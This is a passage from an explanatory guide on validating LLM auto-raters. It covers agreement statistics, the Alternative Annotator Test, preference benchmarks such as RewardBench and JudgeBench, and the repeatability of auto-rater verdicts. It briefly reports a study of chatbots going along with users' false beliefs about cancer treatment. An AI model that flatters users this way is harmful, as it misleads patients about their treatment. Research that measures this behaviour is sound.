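Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's applies the same formula to their ranks. Both suit a team that wants to rank replies, but neither detects leniency. For example, an auto-rater that always scores exactly one point above the human has a correlation of 1 with the human scores.

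The mean difference is the average of the auto-rater's score minus the human score. In this case it is +1, which shows the problem. A team needs this measure whenever it reports an average score or sets a passing mark. On its own, the mean difference can hide large errors, because it is 0 when scores are two points too high on half the replies and two points too low on the other half.

The ICC takes both kinds of error into account:

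ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + error variance)

Suppose the human scores have a variance of 1. The auto-rater that always adds a point makes no random errors, but the one-point gap between the two raters adds a variance of 0.5, so the ICC is 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. Some researchers use a "consistency" version that leaves out the variance between raters, which gives 1 here. Others report the ICC for the average of several raters, which is higher than the ICC for a single rater. An ICC is hard to interpret if its version isn't reported, and this matters for health coaching, where ICCs are common.

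Correlation and ICC both depend on how much the replies vary. If the error variance is 0.5 and the raters are equally strict, the ICC is 0.67 when the variance between replies is 1, but 0.33 when it is 0.25. So both statistics can fall as a coach improves and its worst replies disappear, even if the auto-rater is as accurate as before.

Comparing different statistics across studies is also risky. Li and colleagues found a median raw agreement of 0.83 in 13 studies, a median kappa of 0.78 in 10 and a median correlation of 0.69 in 13. Within a single study, kappa is normally well below raw agreement. The studies covered different tasks, which would explain why the medians for kappa and raw agreement are so close.

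### How the choice of reference moves the figure

When several people have rated each reply, a developer has to decide what counts as agreeing with them, and this decision can matter more than the choice of statistic. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo and four medical experts compared 246 pairs of summaries, choosing A, B or a tie for each. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time. According to Li and colleagues, it agreed with the experts' majority verdict only 51% of the time.

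The lenient standard inflates the figure because the experts often disagreed. All four gave the same verdict on only 19.2% of pairs, and on the rest at least two of the three possible verdicts counted as correct. If all four experts judged every pair, an auto-rater guessing at random would be right a third of the time on the unanimous pairs and at least two thirds of the time on the rest, or at least 60% overall. The 83% is therefore much less impressive than it looks, and adding a fifth expert could have raised it but not lowered it. The majority standard is stricter, but four experts choosing among three verdicts don't always produce a majority.

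A more detailed example comes from Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*. They investigated whether chatbots go along with users who hold false beliefs about cancer treatment. GPT-5-mini rated 1,272 conversations on six criteria and classed each conversation as Strong, Moderate or Weak. To validate it, two medically trained annotators rated 88 pilot conversations and the researchers had their disagreements adjudicated. Two of the criteria gave these rates of agreement:

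| Criterion | Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | Auto-rater and annotator 1 | Auto-rater and annotator 2 | Auto-rater and either annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety guidance | 56.8% | 65.9% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Correcting misattributed advice | 88.6% | 69.3% | 73.9% | 77.3% |

The percentages for safety guidance, which had three possible scores, can be converted back into counts. The annotators agreed on 50 conversations, and the auto-rater matched them on 44. The annotators differed on the other 38, and the auto-rater matched one of them on 37. The last column counts all 37 as agreement, even where adjudication might have chosen the other annotator's score.

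The second criterion, misattributed advice, covered a trap in which the user thanks the chatbot for recommending a treatment that it may never have recommended. To get the point, the chatbot had to say that it had not recommended the treatment. The annotators agreed on 78 conversations, so the criterion was fairly clear, but the auto-rater matched them on only 58 of those. Human disagreement can't explain the other 20 errors. On conversations where the annotators agreed, the auto-rater matched them 88% of the time for safety guidance and 74% for misattributed advice. It was better at judging safety guidance, but the "either annotator" column makes the difference look larger.

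The auto-rater's kappas against the adjudicated scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.56. It was also lenient, rating 61 of the 88 conversations as Strong, compared with 42 after adjudication. Kouzy and colleagues conclude that their main analysis probably understates how often chatbots give unsafe answers.

A bigger problem is that only 2 of the 88 conversations were rated Weak after adjudication, and the study defined unsafe responses as those rated Weak. Even if the auto-rater had caught both, its true catch rate could be as low as 16%. The main finding is that 14.4% of conversations were unsafe when the user's framing went against the medical evidence and 5.1% when it did not. That comparison could still hold if the auto-rater made similar errors in both conditions, but the validation set was too small to check this. Kouzy and colleagues acknowledge that the small validation set limits what they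 can say about the main outcome.

### Why the test needs the agent's own replies

Developers who already have human-written texts with ratings may be tempted to validate the auto-rater on them. The role-play study suggests that this can be very misleading. At each of the 23 turns in its negotiation scenario, participants saw one line by a human author and one by a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. They later rated both for overall quality from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the same lines, given the same background information.

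When Gemini's prompt had no examples, its scores correlated with people's at r = 0.632 on the human-written lines and −0.001 on the model-written ones. The correlation over all the lines was 0.519, which is high enough that it doesn't reveal the failure on model-written lines. A team that had tested this auto-rater only on human-written coaching advice might have approved it and then used it to score an agent, even though its scores couldn't separate the agent's better replies from its worse ones.

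People rated only one of the study's four scenarios, and with 23 lines of each kind, the true correlation on model text could be as high as about 0.4. The model's lines may also have varied less in quality, which would lower the correlation even if the auto-rater judged them equally well. Less variation can't fully explain the low correlation, though, because adding six randomly chosen examples with human ratings to the prompt raised it to 0.659. Using the first six turns as examples raised it only to 0.358. Both sets of examples came from the conversation being tested, so the gain may be smaller on a new conversation.

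An auto-rater can agree with people less on human text than on model text. When Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, rated how natural the lines were, its scores correlated with people's at 0.302 on model text and −0.178 on human text. Small changes in the material can also affect agreement. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. There is no general way to convert a result from one kind of text to another.

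The safest test set for the sleep coach is a random sample of its replies to real users, with new ratings after any major change to the agent. Pilot data is a weaker substitute. In the cancer study, 2% of the pilot conversations were Weak after adjudication, while the auto-rater classed 10% of the main set as Weak even though it was lenient. The pilot probably contained a smaller share of bad conversations than the main set.

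### When an auto-rater may replace a person

None of these statistics has a built-in threshold for good enough agreement. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test, in which an auto-rater may replace human annotators if it represents the group about as well as a typical member does. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

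Suppose three sleep specialists label the same 100 replies. For each reply, the test checks whether the auto-rater or the first specialist is closer to the other two specialists. "Closer" means matching more of their labels or, for numerical scores, having a smaller typical distance from their scores. Say the auto-rater is closer on 18 replies, the first specialist is closer on 22, and they tie on 60. Ties count for both, so the auto-rater is at least as close on 78% of replies and the specialist on 82%.

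The specialist is slightly ahead, but the test includes an allowance, ε, for the fact that human ratings cost more. The auto-rater wins if its percentage is significantly greater than the specialist's percentage minus ε. Calderon and colleagues use an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers. With 0.2, the auto-rater has to beat 62%, and a paired t-test gives

t = (0.04 − 0.20) / 0.063 ≈ −2.5,

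where 0.04 is the specialist's lead and 0.063 is its standard error. The p-value is about 0.007, so the auto-rater wins this comparison. The test then repeats the procedure for the other two specialists and corrects for running several related tests at once. If the auto-rater wins against at least half of the annotators, it passes.

The choice of ε can decide the result. With 0.1 instead of 0.2, the same data give a p-value of about 0.17 and the auto-rater loses. Calderon and colleagues justify the larger ε by the cost of expert time, but in medicine the criteria that require experts are often those where mistakes do the most harm. They do suggest requiring wins against more than half of the annotators when the stakes are high.

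They tried the test with six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some style of prompt. None passed on the tenth, MT-bench, where GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict 68% of the time. Each MT-bench item had only about two expert labels, so after the test set one expert aside, there was usually just one other to compare with. Failing therefore means only that the evidence was too weak for a pass, and doesn't prove that the models were worse than the experts.

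Results also varied between criteria within a dataset. In one dataset, experts rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer youth. Every model passed the test on sensitivity, but all of them failed it on four of the ten criteria, often those that required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. A coaching team should therefore run the test separately for each criterion.

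The test assumes that the items are a random sample of those the auto-rater will rate, and that the annotators' collective view is a fair approximation of the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels, an auto-rater that always predicts the majority vote is optimal by their measure. If one of three specialists recognises a sign of sleep apnoea that the other two miss, the test counts an auto-rater that agrees with her as wrong. The annotators also have to be reasonably consistent with each other, because frequent disagreement makes the comparisons noisy and even a good auto-rater then tends to fail.

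Rare labels cause the opposite problem. If three specialists agree on all 200 replies from before, with 180 safe and 20 unsafe, a program that labels every reply safe matches each specialist on 180 replies and does worse on 20. The program is therefore at least as good as the specialist on 90% of replies, while the specialist is at least as good as the program on 100%. The gap of 0.10 is well within the allowance of 0.20, with t ≈ −4.7, so the program passes against all three specialists without catching any unsafe replies. The auto-rater in the table would get the same result, since it also differs from the people on 20 replies. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified procedure for imbalanced labels, and a team that tests a safety criterion should use it or set a separate minimum for the catch rate.

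The original test is also awkward for teams whose paid raters each see different replies. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it by repeatedly resampling the items, drawing several human ratings for each one, and replacing one of those ratings with the auto-rater's. The auto-rater passes if agreement within the mixed panels is statistically non-inferior to agreement within the all-human panels. This requires evidence that the mixed panels' agreement is not meaningfully lower, so failing to find a difference does not count as a pass. About 100 items are often enough. The effect of rare labels depends on how the team measures agreement. In the example with three unanimous specialists, replacing one with the program that always outputs "safe" lowers average raw agreement only from 100% to 93%, but it lowers Krippendorff's alpha from 1 to about 0.47.

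## How auto-raters score on benchmark preference data

Expert ratings of an agent's own replies are expensive, so a team may start by looking up how a candidate auto-rater scores on public preference benchmarks. The same auto-rater can score 98% on one benchmark and 76% on another, largely because the benchmarks' makers chose the answers and labels differently.

### How a preference benchmark works

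Each item in a preference benchmark has a prompt, two or more answers, and a label marking the best one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives two answers to a question about improving sleep that would make a typical pair. One is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark bedroom. The other gives similar advice with headings, numbered steps and a closing rule of thumb. An auto-rater's accuracy is the share of items on which it picks the labelled answer. Random guessing would score 50% on average with two answers and 25% with four.

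Many of the auto-raters on these benchmarks are *reward models*, which are language models trained on preference data to output a number for one answer at a time. The training usually assumes that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, scores of 2 for answer A and 1 for answer B give A a 73% chance of being preferred. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same chance, because only the difference matters. *RewardBench*, from the Allen Institute for AI, also ignores absolute scores and counts an item as correct if the reward model gives the higher score to the answer labelled as better. An auto-rater that scores every answer far too high can therefore still reach 100%.

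Prompted auto-raters that compare two answers directly can return a tie, or change their verdict when the answers swap places, so benchmarks need a rule for both cases. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) runs every pair in both orders and counts a verdict as correct if the auto-rater picks the right answer twice, or once with a tie the other time. Under this rule, an auto-rater that guesses afresh in each order scores 25%, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0%. An auto-rater that picks the right answer in both orders for 60% of the pairs and guesses on the rest would score 70% under this rule, compared with 80% if each pair ran once.

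### From MT-bench to RewardBench

The first large comparisons used human votes as labels. On MT-bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, leaving out ties. The votes came from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared answers from six models. Zheng and colleagues also used about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type their own questions, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. GPT-4 agreed with these users 87% of the time when ties were left out and 64% when they were included.

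Excluding ties inflates the agreement rates of weak auto-raters. GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with Arena users 83% and 84% of the time when ties were excluded, almost as often as GPT-4, but only 54% and 53% of the time when ties were included. The weaker models gave more ties and contradictory verdicts, and the higher figures exclude those pairs. GPT-3.5's 83% is based on 1,567 of 3,061 votes.

The first RewardBench followed in 2024, with 2,985 prompts covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The best auto-raters now score too high for it to distinguish between them. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) measured 97.6% for a reward model with only 8 billion parameters. Some of the high scores may reflect overlap between training data and test items. Tan and colleagues point out that developers often train reward models on a dataset that supplied some of RewardBench's maths items.

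### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 items. About 70% of the prompts are real, previously unreleased user queries, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. Outside the Ties domain, each item has one right answer and three wrong ones. The labels come from a different source in each domain. The last two columns show the percentage accuracy of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best reward model in the paper, and of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when prompted to judge the answers.

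| Domain | Items | Source of the label | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on whether each answer is accurate | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks the answer | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies a rubric, then a manual check | 96.7 | 88.1 |
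| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to an altered prompt | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers write questions with several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The wrong answers often contain only small errors. For some factuality items, the researchers told a model to insert subtle mistakes. An item on precise instructions might require an answer without the letter u, and its three wrong answers are fluent but use that letter. In the Ties domain, a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. The auto-rater has to score all seven above every wrong answer. It also gets credit for giving the right answers similar scores.

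Scores are also lower when the correct answer has to be ranked first among four answers instead of two. If an auto-rater scores the correct answer above each wrong one 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it ranks the correct answer first on 0.95³, or 86%, of items. Nandakishore measured a Skywork reward model's accuracy at 95.0% on pairs and 87.6% on sets of four.

That 87.6% is the highest score on the sets of four in Nandakishore's October 2026 comparison, but it isn't evidence of progress over the 84.1% in the table because the two averages are calculated differently. Malik and colleagues average the six domains equally, so an item in Ties counts almost five times as much as an item in Focus. Nandakishore leaves out Ties and averages over items. Making those two changes to the Skywork column raises its average from 84.1% to 89.2% with the same verdicts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026)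 also leaves out Ties, but it sets aside 500 of the remaining items for improving the auto-rater's instructions and averages three runs on the rest. RewardBench 2 scores are comparable only if they are averaged over the same items in the same way.

One weakness of the factuality labels is that they come from other auto-raters. Malik and colleagues kept a label only when two models agreed, and checked some examples by hand. But if both models missed the same error, an auto-rater is marked correct for missing it too and wrong for noticing it.

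### JudgeBench

Tan and colleagues wanted labels that didn't depend on anyone's taste, so they used exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems with known answers. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program marked the answers. The researchers kept the questions that GPT-4o had sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one to the same question. A second model checked the marking so that answers didn't count as wrong just because of their format. This produced 350 pairs, 154 of them on general knowledge.

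These pairs are hard because the wrong answers are mistakes a strong model actually makes. One model also wrote both answers in much the same style, so an auto-rater can't do well by preferring the more polished text. GPT-4o itself scored 56.6% with a prompt that told it to work out its own answer first, and 50.9% with a simpler one. Tan and colleagues call this little better than guessing, which is slightly harsh, because guessing scores 50% only if the auto-rater picks the same answer after the order is swapped.

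A model's accuracy at judging answers tracked its accuracy at solving the problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of them, close to its accuracy as an auto-rater. In programming, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the problems but picked the right answer in only 64.3% of the pairs. The overall pattern suggests that an auto-rater that can't work out a weekly average from seven nights of data probably can't reliably check the sleep coach's average.

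Auto-raters also had trouble detecting their own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on the pairs written by GPT-4o but only 44.8% on a second set it had written itself. The second set was somewhat harder for other models too, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by less than three points. This is a reason to avoid using one model as both the coach and the auto-rater, even if it does not favour its own text, because it may fail to detect its own errors.

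The best result in the paper came from OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. It scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest. As o3-mini dates from early 2025, today's strongest models can probably do better. Nandakishore's 2026 figures come from smaller open models, but they have the advantage that the same auto-raters took all three tests:

| Auto-rater | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 without Ties | JudgeBench |
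|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 97.6% | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.8% | 73.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 67.5% | 61.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The two Qwen models had to answer within 64 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. Given how much o3-mini gained from reasoning, their JudgeBench scores may understate what they can do. The three auto-raters rank in the same order on every benchmark, although the scores differ greatly. But Qwen3-32B's nine-point lead over the smaller Qwen model on RewardBench almost disappears on JudgeBench.

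### What the labels measure

A high score on human votes, such as those in MT-bench, shows that an auto-rater can predict which answer the voters would choose, though they may have chosen it for its accuracy, friendliness or formatting. A high score on JudgeBench shows that an auto-rater can tell right answers from wrong ones when a question has a known solution, but not whether it can judge tone or tact. RewardBench 2 is closer to JudgeBench, although its safety labels depend on a view of which requests a model should refuse.

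The sleep coach's Reply B might win a user vote, but it would lose if the label were based on the tracker data. So a team that wants to catch invented causes would learn little from how often an auto-rater agrees with user votes.

An auto-rater can also pick the labelled answer for poor reasons. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained auto-raters to write their own criteria, compare two answers on each criterion and then choose a winner. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written feedback, training that rewarded only the correct final choice raised accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered the share of correct verdicts on single criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. When the researchers also rewarded the single verdicts and used reference criteria to guide the training, the figures rose to 76.7% and 65.8%. A language model helped turn the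 human feedback into reference verdicts, so the percentages for single criteria are approximate. Still, a developer who plans to use an auto-rater's explanations to improve a coach can't assume that they are as good as its choices.

Wrong labels lower the scores of good auto-raters. Suppose 20% of the labels in a two-answer benchmark have been flipped at random. A perfect auto-rater then scores 80%. One that is right 90% of the time matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

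0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

In general, if *a* is the true accuracy and *e* is the share of flipped labels,

measured accuracy = e + a(1 − 2e).

The ten-point gap between the two auto-raters has shrunk to six, so a benchmark needs far more items to detect it. The formula also gives a rough estimate of GPT-4's true accuracy on MT-bench. Two people agreed on 81% of untied votes, which would happen if each made independent random errors on about 11% of pairs. Under that assumption, a perfect auto-rater would agree with a person 89% of the time, and GPT-4's 85% agreement would correspond to a true accuracy of about 94%.

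That estimate is probably too optimistic, because people's errors aren't random. If the 20% of wrong labels all came from voters who were swayed by a confident tone, an auto-rater with the same weakness could score 100% while being right 80% of the time, and a perfect auto-rater would score only 80%. Some votes are also weakly held. When a person's vote on MT-bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. They may have recognized a careless vote, or GPT-4 may just have been persuasive.

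### Ranking systems and judging single answers

An auto-rater that often misjudges single answers can still rank whole systems correctly. Suppose version 1 of the sleep coach gives the better reply to 60% of questions and version 2 to the other 40%. The auto-rater picks the better reply 70% of the time, whichever version wrote it. It will choose version 1 in

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%

of comparisons. With 100 questions, version 1 comes out ahead about 79% of the time. With 1,000, it comes out ahead about 99% of the time, although three in ten of the single verdicts are still wrong.

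This only works if the errors don't favour one version. Suppose version 1 gives the better reply in 60% of comparisons, but version 2 always writes the longer one. The auto-rater picks the better reply 80% of the time when that reply is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter. Its overall accuracy is 68%, hardly worse than before, but it chooses version 1 in only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 44% of comparisons. It therefore ranks the worse version first, and adding more questions makes this wrong ranking more likely.

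Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with people's on the same data, both for models' average win rates and for single pairs of answers. Each of the six MT-bench models had a similar average win rate whether GPT-4 or people did the judging. On single pairs, agreement was about 70% when the two models were similar in quality and nearly 100% when one was much better. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which was barely usable as a chatbot, so ranking them was not very difficult. For a developer comparing two versions of one coach, the 70% figure applies, and the overall figure of 85% is too optimistic.

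Auto-raters can also agree closely with one another on a ranking. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four leading models graded 23 systems on Brazilian judicial exams and produced almost identical rankings, with a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means complete agreement. The ranking therefore probably doesn't depend on which of the four did the grading. Brazilian examiners might still rank the systems differently, because the four auto-raters may share biases.

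Two small auto-raters agreed poorly with people when scoring single answers in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026). The auto-raters and nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The correlation with the average human score was only 0.28 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B, and their scores were on average 23 and 10 points too high, respectively. Noise in the human scores can't explain this, since the average correlation between two people was 0.97, which is unusually high. But one very weak model, a version of GPT-2, wrote all the answers, and stronger auto-raters might do much better.

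### From a benchmark to a deployed agent

There is good evidence that benchmark accuracy predicts some kinds of usefulness. Malik and colleagues had a model write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best answer. Reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores tended to pick better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. Scores in the factuality domain were the best predictor. A team uses an auto-rater in a similar way when its coach drafts several replies and the auto-rater chooses which one to send.

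The link was much weaker when the researchers used 17 of the reward models to train a model. Those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced about equally good results, and some high scorers did badly because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained. The first RewardBench may even have become misleading. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the top models' scores on it and the quality of the models they trained. If developers choose reward models by their benchmark scores, some of the top scorers will be models that fit the benchmark's quirks.

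None of these experiments measures whether auto-raters agree with people about an agent's output. Studies that do measure this have found that agreement varies with the task. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 graded the work of legal research agents, and their kappas with legal experts were 0.73 and 0.72. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared outputs on professional work tasks, and experts agreed with it on 23 of 32 decisions, or 72%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. Agreement measured on one kind of material also may not hold on another. In the role-play study, one auto-rater's scores tracked human ratings of human-written lines but not of model-written ones.

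A high average can also hide poor accuracy on the one kind of case a team cares about. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 97.1% on a test of judging accuracy, but 52 of its 53 errors fell in a single subset, where its accuracy was only 63.1%. An open model, gpt-oss 120b, scored 83.0% on that subset. It would therefore make sense to shortlist auto-raters for the sleep coach by their factuality and safety scores, then test them on the coach's own replies, since RewardBench 2 has no domain for claims about a user's tracker data.

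Testing on real output also shows whether an auto-rater is too strict or too lenient, which accuracy on pairs can't. *Legal Research Bench* uses GPT-5.4 even though Gemini had a slightly higher kappa. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed work about 1.3 times as often as it wrongly passed it, while for Gemini the figure was more than 3 times. The benchmark requires an answer to meet every criterion in its rubric, so small errors in one direction add up. If an auto-rater wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and the errors are independent, a flawless answer passes a ten-item rubric only about 60% of the time.

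## Whether an auto-rater gives the same score twice

Most measurements of an auto-rater's accuracy use one set of its scores. If the auto-rater scores the same replies again, some scores will change, even with the same model and prompt. More may change if someone rewords the prompt or the provider replaces the model. Averaging repeated ratings removes only some of these differences.

### Sampling

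A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose the model puts a probability of 55% on a clarity score of 4 for reply A and 45% on a score of 3. At a temperature of 1, repeated runs return a mix of 4s and 3s averaging 3.55. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so every run returns 4. If the auto-rater writes an explanation first, a different word early in the explanation can also change the score.

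Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models rate the same items three times each at a temperature of 0.6. The models judged whether summaries were factually consistent with their articles (the SummaC benchmark), scored summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria (SummEval), and chose between pairs of MT-bench conversations. The table gives each model's agreement with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, for which 0.8 is a common threshold. The last three columns give each model's accuracy on SummaC against human labels, with consistent and inconsistent summaries weighted equally.

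| Auto-rater | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-bench | One run | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-bench pairs, so any two of its runs agreed, on average, on at most 74%. On SummEval, the DeepSeek and Qwen models were fairly steady in scoring coherence and factual consistency but much less steady in scoring fluency. The summaries hardly differ in fluency, as Gupta and Kumar note in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), and alpha, like the ICC, falls when the items are alike.

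Adding worked examples to the prompt, or telling the model to reason step by step, changed the SummaC alphas by less than 0.02. A majority vote over the three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning sampling off hurts accuracy, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average single run, which is no more than it typically varied between runs. A team that turns sampling off mainly loses the gain from voting.

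### Randomness at temperature zero

Hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. A likely reason is that the provider's computers process many requests together and may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change how the result is rounded. That tiny difference can decide between two almost equally probable tokens.

Norman and colleagues measured the test-retest reliability of 16 auto-raters in March and April 2026, running each item three to five times. The average was 0.943 on MT-bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.98 on both, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.988 on MT-bench to 0.915 on JudgeBench. The researchers suppressed built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so these models might vary more in normal use. They also turned off caching, which would have hidden any variation by returning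 a stored answer to each repeated prompt.

High repeatability at temperature 0 can also be misleading because a single output doesn't show how much the judgment could have varied. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, a 2024 paper, calls this "fixed randomness". In the clarity example, the model returned five identical 4s even though it assigned almost as much probability to a 3. Several runs at a higher temperature would reveal this, and their average would be more informative than the 4.

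### Rewording and layout

Changing the prompt can also change the verdicts, as it did for GPT-4o on JudgeBench. In a limited check, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that stronger models gave more stable verdicts across prompts, and that the order of the model families stayed the same.

The layout of the rated text can also affect the score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software from RAND, a nonprofit research institute, that tests for this. A language model rewrites responses from a benchmark, people can review the rewrites, and the software checks whether the auto-rater gives each one the expected score. Rewrites that alter blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrase the text, or make it longer or shorter should leave the score unchanged. Others, called label flips, should reverse the verdict.

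Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, with roughly ten items per test. FORTRESS and HarmBench ask for yes/no verdicts on harmful responses, and Persuade asks for scores from 1 to 6 on school essays. These are the average percentages of scores that matched the expected one:

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 83.3 | 68.2 | 37.5 |
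| Layout changes (average of three tests) | 78.3 | 55.6 | 42.5 |
| Paraphrase | 57.5 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| Longer version | 65.0 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
| Label flip | 50.0 | 63.3 | not run |

The researchers conclude that layout changes reduce auto-raters' accuracy more than paraphrasing does. Compared with the results for identical copies, only the HarmBench results clearly fit that conclusion. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing reduced accuracy more, and on Persuade the auto-raters were no more accurate with unaltered essays than with rearranged ones. The low Persuade results may mostly reflect how hard it is to match an essay's score exactly. The row for identical copies doesn't measure self-agreement, since an auto-rater that gave the same wrong score every time would get 0%.

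The samples are also very small. If an auto-rater gets 5 out of 10 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 76%. The software is more useful than these first results because a team can run it on its own auto-rater with more items. It can also test auto-raters on agents' behavior by editing records of the agents' actions. In 16 such records with inserted violations, three auto-raters caught 14 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. People had to revise 14 of the 16 edited records before this test. Opus replaced Sonnet 4.5, whose scores had often contradicted its written reasoning.

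### Cycles in pairwise choices

Pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, in which an auto-rater prefers version 1 of the sleep coach to version 2, version 2 to version 3, and version 3 to version 1, so no version is best. Noise can cause a cycle, and so can a rule that the auto-rater applies consistently. Suppose it picks whichever version is better on at least two of three criteria. From best to worst, the versions rank 1, 2, 3 on accuracy, 2, 3, 1 on tone, and 3, 1, 2 on specific advice. Version 1 then beats version 2 on accuracy and advice, version 2 beats version 3 on accuracy and tone, and version 3 beats version 1 on tone and advice. Repeating the comparisons would give the same cycle. Pointwise scores avoid cycles because numbers always have an order.

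Gupta and Kumar had four models compare pairs of summaries by eight systems for each of 30 news articles, running each comparison three times. A group of three summaries forms a cycle if a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of the 56 possible groups formed cycles, compared with 25% for random choices. Yet between 33% and 50% of articles had at least one cycle, and up to 67% did on other criteria. Gupta and Kumar argue that verdicts on particular articles can be unreliable even when the average rate of cycles is low.

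Cycles look more randomly scattered for some models than for others. Llama 3.1 70B produced about 0.45 cycles per article. Random scattering would put at least one cycle in about 36% of articles, and the actual figure was 33%. Mistral Small produced about 2.3 per article, which would affect about 90% of articles if scattered at random, but only half had any, and one article had 17. Some clustering is normal because a single odd verdict can create several cycles, but a team using a model like Mistral Small would do well to look for the questions that cause them.

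Removing the cycles afterwards didn't bring the rankings closer to the human ranking overall. Gupta and Kumar reversed as few verdicts as needed to make each ranking consistent, then compared the order of the eight systems with the human order. Relative to a simple count of wins, this corrected one pair of systems for Llama, got one more pair wrong for GPT-4o-mini and made no difference for the other two raters.

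*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo produced more cycles when the systems it compared were close in quality, as versions of the same coach are likely to be. Rates also differ between auto-raters. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that asking auto-raters to reason before choosing made them more accurate but also produced more cycles, so fewer cycles don't always mean better verdicts.

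### How much repeats help

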